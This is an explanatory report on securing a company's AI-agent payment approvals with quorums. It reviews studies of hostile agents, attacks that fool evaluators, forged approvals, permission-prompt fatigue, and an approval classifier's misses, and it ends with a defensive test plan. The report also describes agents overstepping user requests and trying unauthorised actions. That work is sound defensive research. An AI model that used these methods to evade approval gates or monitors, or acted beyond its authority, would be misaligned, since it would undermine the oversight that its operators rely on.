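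Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

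The test didn't include a quorum, and because of the router mistake it doesn't show that the models could move from one directory to another. They did gain administrator control of a whole domain, which is usually enough to control every machine in it. If all five approvers' machines belong to one domain, the company should assume that an attacker who breaks in once gets all five votes.

The remedy is to put no more than two approvers on any one network and connect the networks only through the gate. Two of the networks could be in separate cloud accounts. If the company discovers a break-in on one network, it can disconnect that network and keep paying suppliers with the three remaining approvers. This fits Haigh's advice to be able to isolate compromised systems while critical services continue.

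Separate networks are easy to reconnect by accident. A shared remote-management tool, login service or source of software updates can give an attacker a path to all five machines. The gate needs its own protected network too.

### Sharing an administrator

No administrator should control more than two approvers, so the company needs at least three administrators. A small company may have to hire an outside contractor for one of these roles.

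The separation fails if one administrator can reset another's password or use a shared emergency account. Even when the separation holds, a thief who has the password for two approvers needs to fool only one more with a forged invoice. Giving every approver its own administrator would prevent this but costs more, which is another reason to require a manager's signature on the largest payments.

### Discussion before voting

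Approvers that start out independent can lose their independence by talking. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu describe this with a formula for the effective number of voters. If the correlation between any two of *n* approvers' errors is *ρ*, the group is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent approvers. Five approvers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth 1.1.

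Suppose that in each round of discussion every approver moves halfway towards the group's average opinion. After three rounds, only an eighth of their original differences remains, but any error in the average stays. The effective number of voters falls towards one. Discussion can also make a strict threshold work like a simple majority vote. Under a five-of-five rule, a single approver that spots a forgery should be able to stop the payment, but the other four may persuade it to approve. This is a mathematical model rather than an experiment, though the tests of visible votes described earlier suggest the same effect.

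Sealed votes prevent this, but they also prevent an approver that notices a problem from warning the others. The company could let that approver name a record for the others to check, without giving an opinion, and then start a new vote. All five approvers would then share one more source.

Agents might also coordinate covertly. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) found that the studies it reviewed had tested complex multi-agent threats less than attacks on single agents.

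### Separating the company's five approvers

The company can apply the same limit to every shared cause, so that none reaches more than two approvers:

| Approver | Model family | Evidence besides the request | Network | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Text of the invoice | Office | IT lead |
| 2 | A | Purchase order | Cloud account 1 | IT lead |
| 3 | B | Delivery record | Cloud account 1 | Server engineer |
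| 4 | B | Supplier's confirmed bank details | Cloud account 2 | Server engineer |
| 5 | C | Earlier payments on the bank's statements | Cloud account 2 | Outside contractor |

Hidden text in an invoice now reaches only approver 1. The purchase order and the delivery record both come from the purchasing system, so a fault there affects approvers 2 and 3. At least two things have to go wrong before a forged invoice gets three votes. Two can be enough, because a weakness in model family A and a break-in at cloud account 2 would together give an attacker four votes.

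Splitting the evidence among the approvers also creates a gap. Approvers 1, 2 and 3 could authorise an otherwise genuine invoice with a thief's account number, because none of them sees the supplier's bank details. The gate should therefore check the account number against the supplier's record and leave the approvers only the questions that need judgement.

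## Testing the design with compromised agents

The company arranged its five approvers so that a single cause should compromise at most two of them. A tester can simulate that case by deliberately making two approvers hostile and sending requests through the system. Researchers have run similar experiments on groups of language-model agents since at least 2024, although most of these experiments gave the group a harder task than voting on a payment.

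### Groups that must agree by talking

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents play a game in which they try to agree on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has up to 50 rounds of messages to settle on one of those starting numbers. No number is better than any other, so an honest agent has no reason to hold out for a particular one. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop.

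Even when every agent was honest, only 41.6% of 600 runs with 4, 8 or 16 agents ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Larger groups did worse. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that some of the others might be malicious cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs per setting. Even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failures were timeouts, and the hostile agents rarely got a group to finish on a bad result, so they damaged liveness much more than safety.

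The rules of the game probably made stalling easier. With four hostile agents in a group of 12, the eight honest agents are exactly the two-thirds needed to stop, so all of them have to vote for it. The honest agents' instructions also said at one point that all agents must propose the same number, which a hostile agent can always prevent. But the hostile agents had to send everyone the same message, a restriction a real attacker wouldn't face.

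Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared a similar game with the theory of Byzantine faults. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and a growing number of hostile ones. Under the *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 rule, 15 honest agents should be able to agree despite up to seven hostile ones. In one set of experiments, with ten runs per setting, the honest agents agreed in seven runs with no hostile agents, one run with two and three runs with four. With six hostile agents, no run succeeded, even with 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

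These failures are consistent with the rule. The rule is that a procedure for reaching agreement exists, but a language model told to cooperate may not follow that procedure.

The company mostly avoids the problem because its approvers don't have to reach a consensus. Each approver votes once, in secret, and the gate counts the votes, so one that stalls withholds only its own vote.

### Discarding extreme values

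Anand and Pappas got much better results when ordinary code filtered the numbers before the models saw them. The filter sorts the numbers and discards the *f* lowest and *f* highest.

Suppose five agents estimate how many servers the company needs tonight. Four honest agents say 20, 22, 23 and 25, and a hostile one says 50. The plain average is 28. With *f* = 1, the filter removes 20 and 50, and the average of the other three numbers is 23.3. The hostile agent would have produced the same average by saying 5,000 or 25. If the filter keeps the hostile agent's number, it must have removed at least one honest number on each side of it, so the number lies within the honest range.

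With the filter in place, the honest agents in the number game agreed in about 100% of runs. All 30 filtered runs succeeded even when the researchers set *f* too high, at 6, with only zero, two or four hostile agents present. The filter also kept working past the theoretical limit, but only because the hostile agents didn't know about it and pushed towards the ends of the range, and the filter removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker who stays inside the honest range could evade it.

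Discarding the highest and lowest values doesn't work for a yes-or-no vote. If both answers are present, it removes one of each and leaves the majority unchanged. For example, with yes as 1 and no as 0, votes of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 1, 1 and 0, so yes still wins.

Filtering also suits numeric estimates better than approvals, because a hostile estimate of 50 servers stands out, while a hostile yes looks exactly like an honest one. A small error in an estimate, such as running 23 servers when 22 would do, does little harm, but the company must either pay a forged invoice or refuse it. It could ask the approvers for risk scores from 0 to 100 and filter those, but it would still need a cutoff between paying and refusing. Near that cutoff, the small influence an attacker keeps after filtering could decide the outcome.

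So the filter is useful for fixing the numbers in a request, such as how many servers to add, but the threshold has to protect the vote itself.

### Choosing among written answers

Other designs let agents compare whole answers. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, drops up to *F* of those that score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. The main comparison is with an older method, CP-WBFT, in which agents trust the confidence that others report, so a hostile agent can claim to be certain and be believed.

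One experiment gave 30 commonsense questions to seven agents. Four ran GPT-5, two ran the weaker GPT-4o, and one was hostile and gave wrong answers with full confidence. When all the agents could talk to each other, six rounds of CP-WBFT cut their average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. With the new method, it stayed at 69.5%.

A harder test put four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol against three hostile ones on HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Before any discussion, the honest agents were right on every problem. After six rounds, they were right on 93% with the new method and 10% with the old one. The new method is clearly better, but a plain vote before any discussion would have scored 100%, since four correct answers outvote three wrong ones. This is a good argument for the company's sealed votes.

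Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents and only one kind of hostile behaviour. They also warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which one group of agents writes answers and a separate group evaluates them. Each evaluator scores every answer on five criteria, which gives a point in five-dimensional space for each answer. The system combines the evaluators' points for an answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores shift the median much less than they would shift an average. The system then selects the answer with the best combined score.

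Jo and Park tested this on a single question with ten answers, one of them from a hostile worker. Eight honest evaluators ran models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen families. Hostile evaluators gave the hostile answer full marks and all the others zero. The system picked a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators but picked the hostile answer with seven, even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered them eight to seven. An honest majority limits how far hostile evaluators can shift the combined scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the best answer ranks first. Because the test used only one question, the exact breaking point means little.

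DecentLLMs has no leader. In Jo and Park's simulations, it took about 221 seconds to choose an answer regardless of how many agents were hostile. In designs where a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it, each hostile leader forced another round, so the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile leaders.

In a later study, *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) found a different way past the evaluators. They built systems for 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In each system, a manager agent handed subtasks to groups of ten agents, which ran a mix of six models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma-4-31B. They made two agents in one group hostile. An attacking model wrote false answers for these two agents, tested the answers on a copy of the system, and revised them for up to 15 rounds.

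When the attacker knew everything about the system, DecentLLMs gave a wrong final answer on 90% to 94% of tasks, depending on the field. The evaluators in this test were honest but believed the false answers. A robust way of combining scores protects against evaluators that lie, but it can't help when honest evaluators are fooled.

Wang and colleagues' own rule, SecMAS, chooses an answer by similarity, without asking a model to judge. Like the H-CSC protocol, it turns each answer into a vector and measures how similar each pair is, with 1 as a perfect match. In a group of *m* agents of which at most *f* are hostile, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it, and SecMAS picks the answer with the highest score. With ten agents and *f* = 2, the sum covers the six closest answers. Two hostile answers can match each other perfectly, but each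 one's score also depends on its similarity to five honest answers.

The attack succeeded on at most 2% of tasks against SecMAS, even when the attacker knew the rule and adapted to it. Attacks worked again when *f* was set too low, as with *f* = 1 and two hostile agents. Setting *f* as high as 4 barely reduced answer quality, so Wang and colleagues suggest choosing *f* = *m*/2 − 1 when the true number of hostile agents is unknown.

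They also prove a guarantee. Suppose the honest answers all have a similarity of more than 1 − *ε* to the correct answer. The chosen answer then has a similarity of more than 1 − *C*²*ε*, where

*C* = 1 + 2√((*m* − *f* − 2)/(*m* − 2*f* − 1)).

(The full theorem also gives the probability that the honest answers are that close.) For ten agents and *f* = 2, *C*² is about 10.2. If honest answers are 0.99 similar to the truth, the chosen one is at least about 0.90 similar, but if they are only 0.90 similar, the bound falls below zero and is useless. Without an attack, the systems' final answers averaged about 0.78 similarity to the reference answers. The individual answers may have been closer, but the experiments seem to be better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem.

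SecMAS would suit a group of agents that write a report for the company. It is a poor fit for approving payments, because two requests that differ only in the account number have nearly the same meaning. The formula also rules out *f* = 2 with five approvers, since *m* − 2*f* − 1 would be zero. Finally, the rule picks the majority view, so it fails when most of the honest agents make the same mistake.

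### When nobody checks the whole

A group of agents can also behave badly when none of them is hostile. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They tested five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs per setting.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.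 On another job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. The teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data and therefore to discover that it missed patients. When an agent did notice, it often treated the problem as belonging to another agent's module. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the recommender results less well.

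Several obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including a group chat and having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Results were best when the manager both wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file in it.

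Hagag, Anderson and colleagues found a related effect with a malicious user in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026). A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of a set of harmful browser tasks. When an orchestrator split the same tasks between two specialists, the system completed 38%, apparently because each specialist saw only harmless-looking steps. Splitting the work doesn't always make things worse, since the system completed only 3% when the orchestrator took back control after every action.

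The company's approvers are vulnerable to this because each sees different evidence. The approver with the delivery record might notice an odd amount and assume that the approver with the purchase order will deal with it. A safety lead could help, but the lead in the experiment could change anything. In an assume-breach design, an agent with that much power is a single point of failure.

A safer version is a sixth agent that sees all the evidence but has no vote. If it voted, it would share a source with every other approver. It could send any request to a manager but couldn't approve one, so an attacker who took it over could cause delays but not theft. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a lead with so little power, so the company should test whether one still helps.

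### What hostile approvers do to a vote of three in five

A three-of-five rule withstands two compromised approvers as long as the other three make no mistakes. The table below uses the earlier assumptions that each honest approver independently accepts 5% of forged invoices and refuses 10% of real ones. The compromised approvers accept every forged invoice and refuse every real one.

| Hostile approvers | Forged invoices authorised | Real invoices blocked |
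|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

With two hostile approvers, the attacker needs only one mistake from the other three. To keep the forgery rate below 1%, each honest approver would have to be wrong less than about 0.33% of the time. Requiring four approvals would cut the rate to about 0.7%, but then two hostile approvers could block every payment. Under the existing design, two compromised approvers can neither give the attacker control of the account nor stop work altogether. But the system performs much worse while they remain, so it is important to find and replace them quickly.

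A test therefore has to distinguish an agent's bad judgement from a failure of the approval gate. Zhu and colleagues did this with compromised signers. In several settings with too few compromised signers to approve an action, Nemotron still tried to carry it out in 40% to 50% of trials. Claude never tried in such cases, but when a rule required two separate signers and both were compromised, it tried in a third of trials. A tester needs to record both attempts and completed actions, because completed actions alone would hide the difference between these models, and attempts alone would make it look as if the gate had failed.

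For the same reason, Safin and colleagues measure separately how often an attack bypasses an agent's judgement and how often an unsafe action takes place. In their harshest test, a hostile routine replaced the validator and forged an approval every time, so the bypass rate was 100%. Every unsafe action went through when there was no independent check, and none did with the full set of checks. They then gave the attacker the signing key. A signature check alone stopped nothing, but a separate list of permitted actions still stopped every unsafe action. The company's gate has similar rules, namely its spending limits and its check of the supplier's account number, and the tests should include correctly signed requests that break them.

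Failed attacks can do damage too. When Safin and colleagues planted a forged approval in a document, it never led to an unsafe action, but the validator then rejected about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model call to remove such claims beforehand reduced this to 7%. The tester should therefore include real invoices containing hostile text and count how many go unpaid.

### How many trials a claim needs

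Suppose the company wants to claim that its system authorises fewer than 1% of forged requests. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 300 trials. In general, it takes about 3/*p* independent trials with no failures to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
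|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 95 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

A tester who fixes the cause of a failure has to restart the count, because the fix makes a new system.

The trials also have to differ from one another. Sending the same forged invoice 300 times mostly tests one invoice. In the tests with the hostile validator, 24 unsafe tasks ran three times each with identical results. Treating these as 72 separate trials would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 4%. It is more accurate to count 24 trials, which only support a limit of about 12%.

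If attackers can adapt, each trial should cover an attacker's whole series of attempts. For example, if an attacker gets 100 tries at wording an invoice, all 100 make up one trial, which counts as a failure of the defense if any try succeeds. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is "below 1%" would require 300 such trials, or 30,000 invoices, and the claim would hold only for attackers about as good as the one in the test.

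When some failures are certain, the tester should estimate the failure rate instead of hoping for a run without any. If the true rate is 14%, 300 trials would give an estimate accurate to within about four percentage points.

### The test plan

The company should run these tests on a copy of its system, with dummy secrets and the bank's test service. It should first lower the approval threshold to one and check that a single hostile approver can get a forged payment through. If the payment fails, something other than the threshold is blocking the requests, and clean results from the later tests wouldn't show that the threshold works.

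A simple script can play the hostile approver. Because votes are sealed, it can only vote the wrong way, stay silent, vote twice or send a malformed vote. If the company let approvers talk to each other, it would need a more capable adversary than a script.

| Test | Pass condition | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Two hostile approvers, with scripts that always vote correctly as the other three | The gate authorises no forged request and every real one | All 10 possible pairs, for every kind of request that needs a quorum |
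| Two hostile approvers, with the real models as the other three | Both error rates stay below limits that the company set in advance | 300 forged and 300 real requests |
| Three hostile approvers | Losses stay within a limit that the company set in advance, and nothing that needs a manager happens without one | All 10 groups of three, for every kind of request |
| Orchestrator switched off, then hostile | No unauthorised action, and urgent payments still go out on time | 300, at random moments, for a claim of below 1% |
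| Approved action altered | The gate rejects every altered version | Every field, then 3,000 random changes for a claim of below 0.1% |
| Approval replayed | The bank makes exactly one payment | 3,000, with restarts at random moments, for a claim of below 0.1% |
| One share lost, then two | The remaining holders can still use the key, and no two holders can | All 5 single losses, and all 10 pairs |

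The first two tests differ only in whether scripts or real models act as the honest approvers. If even one forged request gets through when the scripts vote correctly, the gate has a bug. With real models, some forged requests will get through, and the test measures how many.

When three approvers are hostile, forged payments will go through, so the test measures how much damage they can do. It would show that the cumulative limits in the company's inventory cover only payments made without a vote. Three hostile approvers and a compromised payer could send $20,000 at a time to a known supplier whose bank account the thief controls, and repeat this with new invoice numbers until the money ran out. The company needs another cumulative limit for payments that the agents approve, perhaps $60,000 in any 24 hours, above which a manager has to sign. The same three approvers could also let the server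 agent install hostile code, which is a strong reason to require a manager's signature there.

The tester should switch off the orchestrator at each stage of a request, including just after the gate has contacted the bank, to check whether the gate can collect votes without it. While it is off, the payer should still be able to submit an urgent invoice directly to the gate. Restarting it shouldn't cause a second payment. Next, the tester has the orchestrator send the approvers a false summary, start new agents and submit votes from those agents. The gate should reject the votes because the new agents aren't in its registry.

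To test whether the gate catches changes to an approved action, the tester collects three valid signatures and then alters the request before it reaches the gate. The tester should try changing the amount, the account, the expiry time and the name of the system, and adding a second copy of a field with a different value. These trials don't need a language model, so running 3,000 of them takes little compute. The tester should then check that the gate accepts the unaltered request, since a gate that rejects everything would also pass the trials with altered requests.

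The replay test resubmits a used approval immediately and after it has expired, and sends one from the test system to another copy set up as the live system. It should also submit the same approval twice at the same moment. The hardest case is a lost reply from the bank, which can lead the payer to request the same payment again. In this case the tester should check the bank's record, since the gate's log might show one payment when the bank made two.

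Finally, the tester deletes one approver's share and then a second, and asks the remaining approvers to decrypt a backup or sign a payment. They should succeed and then be able to restore the missing shares. After a refresh, the tester combines two new shares with an old one, which should fail. Losing a third share should make the key unusable, and the company should practise its emergency procedure for that case.

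## Human approvers and lessons from quorums in long use

Payments above $20,000 need a manager's signature as well as the agents' votes. The manager is useful mainly because she fails in different ways from a language model. She won't follow instructions hidden in an invoice, and she can check whether Harlow Metals really changed banks by phoning a number she already had. But she also gets tired, believes what her screen shows, and is sometimes away on holiday.

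The earlier estimate that a manager's signature would cut authorised forgeries to about 0.01% assumed that each manager wrongly approves only 5% of forgeries. Evidence from coding agents suggests that people who approve requests all day wrongly approve a much larger share.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before every file change, command or network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and that approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading, appeared within weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than one command in a long series.

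A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Part of the decline may also be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

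An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, so the two tended to miss the same commands. Adding the testers' judgement to the reviewer's would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic makes the reviewer, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the testers' result is poor even without it.

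With the 1% common cause described earlier, the five agents authorise 1.06% of forged invoices. If the finance manager did no better than the testers, her review would cut that only to about 0.92%.

Anthropic first responded with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network connections that the agent can reach. The agent can work freely inside those limits, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

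The second response was auto mode, in which a language model, called the classifier, decides whether to block each potentially risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Reading those as well made the classifier worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request. This finding supports the company's choice to keep the payer's notes away from its approvers.

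In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't permit it to overwrite the project's history. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person.

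Auto mode became the default for most individual and team accounts in August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why fewer prompts may not be enough

One experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not be a simple cure for fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages.

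People who had to decide on every action stopped 60% of the seven overreaching ones. Another group, which first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, stopped 40%. This group saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Most of their rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision.

The two groups saw different sets of prompts, because anyone who had chosen "never" was not asked again. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters later. But the rule-setters had the higher approval rate for each of the seven actions. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Some may have been happy to buy the insurance, so the study is better evidence about agents exceeding their instructions than about fraud.

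The content of a prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. A request to run *python3 setup.py* looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The finance manager has the same problem if her screen shows "update supplier record 418" instead of "send all future payments for Harlow Metals to a new account".

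Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended on their trust in it, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The study recommends that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If the finance manager refuses a payment because she thinks a thief controls the destination account, the gate should let her block that account as well. Otherwise the payer may request another payment to the same account with a slightly different invoice.

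An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately. For example, a compromised payer could submit 60 genuine invoices before a forged one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and describes how a guard that requests approval 300 times can produce a worse outcome than one that requests it five times. Its results come from modelling, not from a study of people.

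### Whether a person must approve every irreversible act

Officials and practitioners disagree about how much a person has to approve. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said at a conference that October that the human "has always to be in the loop". At the same event Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would have the tools, continuously monitored and with restricted privileges, do the work and report back.

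Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, told Global Security Mag that only an authenticated human should approve an irreversible or high-consequence action, and should do so with a fingerprint on a trusted device. He rejects approval by email, pop-up or another agent, because an attacker who has compromised an agent might be able to supply those approvals too. The Five Eyes agencies also want a person to approve high-stakes actions.

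Phogat and Rojas may disagree less than it seems, since a person can stay in the loop without approving each step. Surace's rule is harder to reconcile with limited staff, because "irreversible" covers so much. Almost every payment the company makes is irreversible without outside help, including a $400 payment for printer paper. If a manager had to approve them all, she would soon review them no more carefully than a tester who has already seen 50 prompts.

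Possible loss is a better criterion, and the company already reserves managers' signatures for the most damaging actions in its inventory. Removing the managers from those approvals would also be a mistake, because a manager who sees only a few large requests a week has time to investigate each one.

Quorum approval can also be too slow. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, a guide to its quorum service, advises against using the service for operations that must happen immediately. Stopping an attack is the clearest example, since the company shouldn't need three votes and a signature to freeze its bank credential while a thief is using it.

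### Quorums that people already run

Organisations have used quorums of people for much longer than anyone has used quorums of agents. Thieves defeated the last two in this table.

| System | Approvals needed | What the quorum protects |
|---|---|---|
| Internet root zone, normal use | 3 of 7 | Use of the key that signs the root zone's other keys |
| Internet root zone, recovery | 5 of 7 | The key that encrypts the backups |
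| HashiCorp Vault | 3 of 5 by default | Starting a server that stores passwords and keys |
| AWS backup vaults | At least 2, from a team of 3 to 20 | Access to isolated backups |
| Anthropic's model weights | 2 parties | Access to the files that make up a model |
| Ronin bridge, 2022 | 5 of 9 | Withdrawals of cryptocurrency |
| Bybit's wallet, 2025 | 3 signatures | Transfers, and the program controlling the wallet |

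### The key at the root of the internet

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of computers. Its root zone lists the servers responsible for .com, .nl and every other top-level domain, and a signing key lets other computers check that the list is genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, uses this key in ceremonies that anyone can watch online. The key stays inside secure hardware at two sites, in California and Virginia.

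IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that holds the key and to stay present while it is active. The officers come from separate organisations, none affiliated with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, which signs the root zone day to day. The policy publicly sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344, so the PIN keeps nobody out, but officers can't be locked out by forgetting it. The protection comes from the cards, the safes and the requirement that three officers attend.

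A second group holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and recovering that key takes five of the seven shares. The threshold is presumably higher because these holders keep their shares outside the guarded sites. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. A similar check might have prevented the failure of the IACR's 2025 election, whose results could not be decrypted because a trustee had lost their private key.

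The system has a good safety record. IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception. Its best-documented problems have been with liveness, and two of them occurred within three months of each other.

In February 2020, a safe failed to open during lock maintenance the day before a ceremony, according to Kim Davies, the head of IANA, whose account Kühne gives in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days. One of the officers wrote in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that three of them were able to stay for the delayed ceremony, which was exactly the threshold. If one more had needed to leave, ICANN would have had to reschedule or change its plans. Having seven officers didn't prevent the delay, because all of them needed the same safe.

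Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN had chosen people from around the world to make collusion harder, but this also meant that travel restrictions could keep many of them away at once. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how the absent officers sent their credentials to different ICANN staff members and took part remotely while seven people held the April ceremony. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year.

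The number of credentials hadn't changed, but separation was lost because one organisation's staff now held enough of them to activate the key. ICANN limited the risk by giving each credential to a different person, getting its board's approval and broadcasting the ceremony. The company could plan for the same problem by deciding in advance who may stand in for an absent manager, and for how long.

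Replacing a widely trusted key, such as the root key, is also slow. Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026. The root servers had been publishing that key since January 2025 so that other computers could add it to their trusted keys. ICANN said the change went as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. It will revoke the old key in January 2027.

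### Unsealing a secrets store

HashiCorp Vault is a program that stores passwords and keys for other programs. A server that has just started can't read its encrypted data until it is unsealed. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* explains that, by default, Vault uses Shamir's scheme to split the key needed for unsealing. Antwi (2026), in *HashiCorp Vault*, reports defaults of five shares and a threshold of three. The holders enter their shares one at a time, possibly from different machines, until the server can rebuild the key.

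This quorum is needed only to unseal the server. Once three people have done so, the server stays unsealed until it restarts, hits a serious storage error or receives an order to seal. During that time, an agent with a valid login can read the secrets it has access to without asking the people who hold the key shares. A company that wants approval for each payment needs another quorum at the step where payments are released.

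A single operator with full privileges can seal the server again. The company should copy this asymmetry by letting either manager freeze the bank credential alone but requiring a quorum to lift the freeze. A compromised manager could then use the freeze to stop payments, but not to steal anything.

Many companies stop using the quorum for restarts. Key holders must enter three shares on each server, so restarting a cluster of three servers takes nine entries, perhaps at night. HashiCorp says most users will be better off with Auto Unseal, which has a trusted device or service unlock the servers instead. A quorum still has to authorise rarer operations, such as creating a new login with full access. This division seems sensible, as long as the company counts the trusted service among the components an attacker could compromise.

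### Approvals in a cloud service

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers multi-party approval for a few operations. The main one is opening access to a "logically air-gapped" backup vault, which keeps copies of data out of reach of an attacker who has taken over a customer's main account. According to AWS re:Post, there must be 3 to 20 approvers, at least two of whom must agree.

AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends managing the approvers in a separate recovery organisation (an "organisation" is AWS's term for a group of accounts under common control). An administrator who takes over the main organisation then can't simply appoint new approvers. They also can't detach the approval team from the vault, because the team has to approve its own removal.

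AWS can create and store approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, and vaults in other regions depend on it. A customer recovering from a disaster in another region therefore needs Northern Virginia to be working too.

Since May 2026, approvers must also enter a six-digit code sent by email (AWS, 2026). The code makes a stolen login less useful, but it wouldn't satisfy Surace because it still relies on email.

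### Access to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger security that included two-party authorisation for access to model weights. This is evidence that a leading developer considers the delay from a second approval acceptable, but there seem to be no public figures on how often the second party refuses a request, so it is not evidence of how well people review.

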